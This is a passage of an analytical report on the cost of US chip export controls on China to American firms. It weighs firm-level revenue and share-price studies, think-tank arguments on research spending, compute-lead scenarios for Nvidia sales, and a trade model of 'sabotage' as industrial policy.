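Adding these figures together would be misleading because one covers a single quarter, the others cover a year, and the last concerns a different rule. They are also forecasts, and the companies made the 2022 ones within three weeks of the announcement. The US government suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025, shortly after the 2025 forecast, so most of that $600 million loss probably never happened.

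### Comparing affected firms with similar exporters

All these company figures depend on the firm's own view of what it would have sold without the controls. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024, revised February 2025) uses other firms as the counterfactual instead. It examines US firms that had Chinese customers on the Entity List or one of two similar Commerce Department lists. It compares them with US firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers, or none yet. The comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after.

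Suppose a supplier's revenue rises from $100 million to $104 million after its customer is listed, while revenue at similar exporters rises from $100 million to $113 million. The supplier has grown, but its revenue is about 8% below the $113 million expected from the comparison. This method removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as a general tariff or a slowdown in the industry.

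Crosignani and colleagues found that revenue at affected suppliers fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison firms. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 3% to 14%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of the affected firms' average, and employment fell by 6.6%.

Capital spending did not fall significantly. This is a little reassuring about the long-term damage that Varas and Varadarajan predicted, but it doesn't test their forecast directly, because they expected the damage to come through research budgets, which Crosignani and colleagues did not measure.

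The study gives some support to another part of that forecast, that suppliers would also lose sales to Chinese customers whom the rules did not target. After a listing, affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than expected from the comparison, and they formed fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues report that new relationships fell by 60% to 68%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error, because their regression coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 imply a fall of about 38% to 41%.

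The data show when these relationships ended but not which side ended them. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that US suppliers feared that their goods would be resold to listed companies or that more companies would be listed. Varas and Varadarajan had expected Chinese customers to leave as a precaution. Both may have happened. The suppliers' total number of customers fell by about 13%, and they gained no significant number of new ones in the United States or allied countries over the next three years.

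### Where the $130 billion comes from

Crosignani and colleagues also measured how suppliers' share prices reacted when a customer was listed. They used earlier trading to predict how each supplier's shares would move with the wider market, then compared the prediction with the actual movement around the announcement. Over the following 20 trading days, the shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than predicted.

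The average affected firm lost $857 million of market value. Multiplying by 156 firms gives about $134 billion, which the study rounds down to $130 billion. The total counts each firm once, although the sample contains 250 listings. Because those listings span 2010 to 2022, the total combines price falls from many different dates.

Share-price reactions varied widely around the average. After at least a quarter of the listings, the supplier's shares did better than predicted. Large firms probably account for most of the dollar total. An average loss of $857 million, at 2.5% of market value, implies an average market value of about $34 billion, while the median affected supplier had assets of only $1.9 billion.

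Share prices fell by 2.5%, far less than they should have if investors had expected the 25% cut in operating profit to be permanent. Investors may have expected the damage to be temporary or underestimated it, or the accounting estimate may be too high. Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers on average, so an 8.6% fall in revenue is large unless those customers placed unusually big orders.

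The study's handling of repeat listings may have raised its accounting estimates. The Commerce Department sometimes listed the same Chinese customer several times, for instance by adding subsidiaries. Crosignani and colleagues kept such a case in their main analysis of revenue and employment only if the supplier's share price reacted worst to the first listing. This removed 17 of 156 cases, which they describe as listings that barely affected the supplier, so the average effect looks larger than it was across all affected firms. They report that including these cases gives similar but noisier results. The $130 billion figure does not depend on this choice.

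The results also can't be read as losses for US chip firms. The sample covers all industries, with many suppliers in electronics and industrial machinery. The company accounts end in 2022, which is too early to show the effect of the October 2022 chip controls, let alone the restrictions on the H20. Those later rules would be hard to study in the same way because they apply to customers across China. Exporters with no listed customers could also lose sales, so they could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without the controls.

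## How analysts weigh lost sales against security

Analysts who accept the same loss figures can still disagree about the export controls. Some accept the lost revenue in order to keep advanced chips from China's military and AI companies. Others argue that the loss weakens American security, because chip firms fund research from revenue and need that research to stay ahead. If they are right, a large enough loss would defeat the purpose of the controls. Researchers can test part of this dispute by checking whether the affected firms cut their research.

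### What happened to research spending

Andreas Schumacher looked for such cuts among the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a chip-stock index, in September 2024. Some of them are based in allied countries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the study as *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* Schumacher used the companies' earnings calls to identify which were affected by the Huawei listing of May 2019, which by the controls of October 2022, and which by neither. He then compared each group's spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

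| Increase over the previous two years | Affected firms | Other firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research spending after May 2019 | about 30% | about 30% |
| Patent filings after May 2019 | 21% | 12% |
| Research spending after October 2022 | 68% | 27% |

The controls may have held back the affected firms' research spending even though it rose by 68%. The 2022 rules targeted chips for AI data centres and the tools that make them, so the affected firms were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as Schumacher points out. If AI demand alone would have raised their research spending by 80%, for example, then the controls reduced that increase by 12 percentage points, even though the firms remained far ahead of the others.

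The choice of companies may also hide damage, because Schumacher used the index as it stood at the end of the period. A firm badly hurt by the controls might have dropped out by then.

The 2019 comparison is more informative because the AI boom had not yet begun. If lost Huawei sales had set off the cycle BCG predicted, in which lower revenue reduces research spending and leads to further lost sales, affected firms should have fallen behind, but they kept pace. This is evidence against a large effect from the early restrictions, though a sample of 30 firms could easily miss a small one. It is only weak evidence about the effect of a full ban.

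Other CSIS researchers are more worried. In *Collateral Damage*, Gupta, Borges and Palazzi warn that the same feedback could become a "death spiral". They acknowledge that the New York Fed study found stable capital spending at affected firms. They also attribute the study's estimate of $130 billion in lost market value to the October 2022 announcement, although the figure combines listings from 2010 to 2022.

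### The case that the costs are too high

In CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell make a broader case against relying on the controls. They call the idea that the controls can significantly slow China "a hypothesis—nothing more", and argue that China is cutting US firms' market share, which leaves those firms less money to develop the next generation of technology. Chinese chipmakers with state support can keep operating at a loss, while American firms have to make a profit.

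Even so, they see "no way back" to the earlier trade, partly because Chinese customers no longer consider the United States a reliable supplier. If they are right, lifting the controls would recover only part of the lost sales.

In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, the same three researchers call the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They add that American firms reportedly find it harder to follow the Chinese industry with a smaller presence in China, a drawback that revenue figures don't measure. They still think it makes sense to keep the most advanced technology from China, but they want much more public money for chip research at home.

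Analysts' evidence that Chinese suppliers are replacing American ones is strongest for chipmaking equipment. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Chinese toolmakers had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Many American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were still rising, but much more slowly than if Chinese customers were not replacing US equipment.

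ITIF, the think tank behind the $77 billion estimate, objects mainly to the controls on chips. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the US market is too small to fund globally competitive technology firms, and that blocking American suppliers gives Chinese ones more customers. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* supports the H200 sales because they move money from Chinese competitors to American research. ITIF opposes the government's 25% share for the same reason.

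ITIF also wants Chinese developers to keep using CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, because those who switch to Huawei's alternative may not come back. Nvidia made a similar argument in November 2025, when it said America had to be the platform of choice for businesses everywhere, including China (S&P Global, 2025).

The argument that sales to China fund research depends on how much Nvidia can sell there. At the share of revenue that US chip firms usually spend on research, its $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 would pay for less than $500 million of research.

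ITIF accepts some lost revenue for the sake of security. It supports controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which it considers a better way to slow China, and acknowledges that they impose real costs on American and allied toolmakers.

### An exchange over costs and benefits

CSIS published a debate on these questions. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, Marco Macchiavelli, a finance professor and co-author of the New York Fed study, argues that the controls hurt the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS replied to him.

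Macchiavelli argues that affected firms cannot easily replace their Chinese customers. Girishankar and Borman accept that the controls reduce sales, but consider a firm's position relative to its competitors more important. They see a greater danger in foreign suppliers filling the gap and helping China catch up, so they argue that allies need to impose matching controls. Matching controls would address competition from Dutch or Japanese firms, but not from Chinese firms, which gain customers at home even if every ally cooperates.

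Macchiavelli also points to smuggling and front companies. Girishankar and Borman reply that Chinese AI developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips, which shows that the controls cause delay and expense. The first buyer of a smuggled chip has usually paid the American firm for it, so smuggling reduces both lost sales and the security benefit.

Macchiavelli's last objection is that the controls may push China towards independence and so deprive the United States of its leverage. He concedes there is little evidence on the size of this effect. Girishankar and Borman reply that China's self-sufficiency drive began before the current controls, and that the controls have given the United States time. They add that this time is valuable only if the country uses it to invest and innovate.

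### How much computing power China would gain

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has made the most detailed case for accepting the lost sales. Its 2025 paper *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* considers the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of the company's flagship B300 at about half the price. The paper estimates how much more new computing power the United States would get than China in 2026.

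It assumes that American companies will design chips equal to 6.89 million B300s that year and that US buyers will get three-quarters of those not sold to China. Chinese firms will make the equivalent of 167,000. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would therefore get about 5.17 million, a lead of 31 to 1. Sales to China raise the Chinese total and, if chipmakers cannot increase output, also reduce the American total.

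| Scenario for 2026 | US lead if output can grow | US lead if output is fixed | Implied sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 | 31 to 1 | None |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of US chips | 11.7 to 1 | 11.2 to 1 | None |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | about $51 billion |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | about $88 billion |
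| All US AI chip firms sell heavily to China | 1.6 to 1 | China leads 1.1 to 1 | Not calculated |

IFP gives Nvidia's China sales only as shares of revenue and does not compare a dollar loss with the security benefit. The dollar amounts in the table are a rough calculation from IFP's volumes and its reported B30A price of about $22,500. By this estimate, refusing the smaller quantity would cost Nvidia up to $51 billion a year and keep the US lead at nearly 12 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, if smuggling continues. IFP does not estimate the value of the larger lead, so these figures cannot show whether it justifies the lost sales.

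IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeats the exercise for the H200. Without exports or smuggling, the American lead in computing power would be between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1. The higher figure assumes that American developers make full use of 4-bit calculation, which Blackwell chips support but Hopper chips do not. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce the lead to between 1.2 to 1 and 6.7 to 1. IFP estimates that Chinese labs could then match the best American training systems for about 50% more money.

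These ratios cover only chips made in 2026, so they overstate how quickly the balance of all installed computing power would change. ITIF also doubts that China needs the chips. It puts China's share of the world's data-centre computing power at about a quarter, against 44% for the United States, and believes China has spare capacity. IFP estimates a fivefold US lead in AI supercomputers and notes that Chinese companies repeatedly name chip shortages as their main constraint. The two organisations measure different things, but if China does have spare capacity, it is harder to explain the strong Chinese demand for H200s that ITIF expects to fund American research.

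Phillips-Robins (2025) argues in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that the number of chips sold matters more than the decision to sell them. A couple of hundred thousand H200s would leave the United States with a large lead, and many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad. Millions could threaten that lead. He also warns that, whatever the volume, allies may ask why they should give up their own sales to China if the United States is selling AI chips there.

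Sales in 2026 were closer to his low figure. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October equals roughly 90,000 chips at the reported price of $27,000 each. Even with the about 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong, the total is far below the two million that IFP expected China to buy in a year without limits. IFP noted in December 2025 that Beijing was not restricting the H200, but Chinese import curbs later held back sales.

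### Whether other customers would buy the chips

Restrictions reduce chipmakers' revenue less when capacity is short and they can sell to other buyers instead. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in Tom's Hardware that every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use. He was supporting the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers first choice. IFP makes the same argument about the memory, packaging and silicon wafers that different AI chips share. It adds that Nvidia probably earns a higher margin on a wafer of Blackwell chips than on one of H200s. Blocking H200 sales to China could therefore raise Nvidia's profit when capacity is short.

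Nvidia replied that the shortage "doesn't exist", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA & AMD Could Be ‘Forced’ To Sell Their GPUs to American Customers First*. If there is no shortage, Nvidia would lose the full value of any Chinese orders it refused.

Other buyers appear to have made up for some of the lost sales, but not all. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips*, the first controls did little harm to US chipmakers because demand exceeded supply, while later ones hurt sales more. In 2023, Nvidia expected little near-term financial impact from tighter rules but warned of a permanent loss of opportunity (Butts, *Nvidia sees ‘permanent loss’ of business opportunity*). After the October 2023 controls, however, Nvidia's Colette Kress said the company's guidance would have been higher without them (Fortune, 2023), which implies that Nvidia could not sell everything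 elsewhere at the same price.

The timing of restrictions also matters, because Nvidia can use spare factory capacity for another product but could resell only a small part of its finished H20s outside China.

### Whether China would replace American chips anyway

Supporters of the controls also argue that China will eventually stop buying American chips whatever Washington does, so US firms lose only temporary sales. Suppose US firms could sell China $10 billion of chips a year until Chinese suppliers replace them in five years. A ban would cost them $50 billion. But if continued American sales would delay that replacement by three years, the ban would cost $80 billion and also help Chinese competitors catch up sooner.

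ITIF believes that selling American chips to China slows the country's chip industry by depriving Chinese chipmakers of customers and money. IFP replies that Chinese chipmakers are short of production capacity, not customers. It expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be only 1% to 2% of American firms' output, so Chinese buyers would take every Huawei chip even if they could buy H200s. American chips would then add to China's computing power without slowing its industry.

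IFP's reply is convincing while the production limits last, but those limits may be easing. IFP itself cites a forecast that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, will increase its output of Huawei AI processors about 2.75 times during 2026. As output grows, Chinese chipmakers will need more customers and ITIF's argument will get stronger. In response, IFP proposes tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment.

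Evidence from an older rule supports the claim that controls encourage Chinese research. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses. They compared outcomes for Chinese firms across restricted goods and goods that had narrowly escaped the rule. Affected firms increased research spending by 49.1% and patenting by 41.3%. However, more patents do not necessarily lead to competitive AI chips, especially without the machines to make the chips.

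Both sides cite Beijing's own restrictions as evidence. ITIF argued that China's decision in September 2025 to stop its companies buying Nvidia chips showed that the earlier American ban had been giving China what it wanted. IFP concluded that Beijing would protect demand for Chinese chips regardless of US policy. China's 2026 import curbs fit IFP's view better, because American sales can't do much to slow Chinese chipmakers if Beijing limits those sales.

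The value of a delay also depends on how fast AI develops. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* asks whether transformative AI will arrive within two to three years or take a decade or more. If it arrives soon, a temporary lead could be worth a large loss of sales. If it takes longer, China may have its own advanced chips by then, which would end the lead that American firms gave up revenue for.

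### Could restrictions make the United States richer?

*Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) leaves security aside and examines whether damaging a foreign chip industry could raise American incomes. It defines "sabotage" as any policy that makes foreign producers less productive, including restrictions on technology.

In a basic trade model, each country makes the goods it can produce more cheaply. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make abroad and $12 in the United States. If restrictions raise the foreign cost to $11, Americans still import the chip and pay $1 more. If the foreign cost rises to $15, production moves to the United States. Americans then pay $2 more for the chip, but higher demand for American workers raises their wages relative to foreign wages, which makes other imports more affordable. The United States gains if that benefit is larger than the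 extra cost of making chips at home.

For semiconductors, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman find that partial sabotage would lower US real income and comprehensive sabotage would raise it, using a more realistic version of their model in which American and foreign chips are imperfect substitutes. Both effects are small because chips make up only about 0.5% of consumption. The gain from comprehensive sabotage also shrinks if trade responds strongly to cost differences, and even a large amount of sabotage then helps the US less than a small improvement in foreign productivity.

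The result does not offset Nvidia's lost sales. The model covers the effects of lower foreign productivity but not the cost of the policy that causes it, such as a ban on selling chips to China. It also leaves out foreign retaliation and the way chipmakers improve with experience. In the model, "foreign" means every country outside the United States, and those countries together supply 57% of American chips. China makes only some of those, so even shutting down its chip industry completely could amount to partial sabotage and leave Americans poorer.
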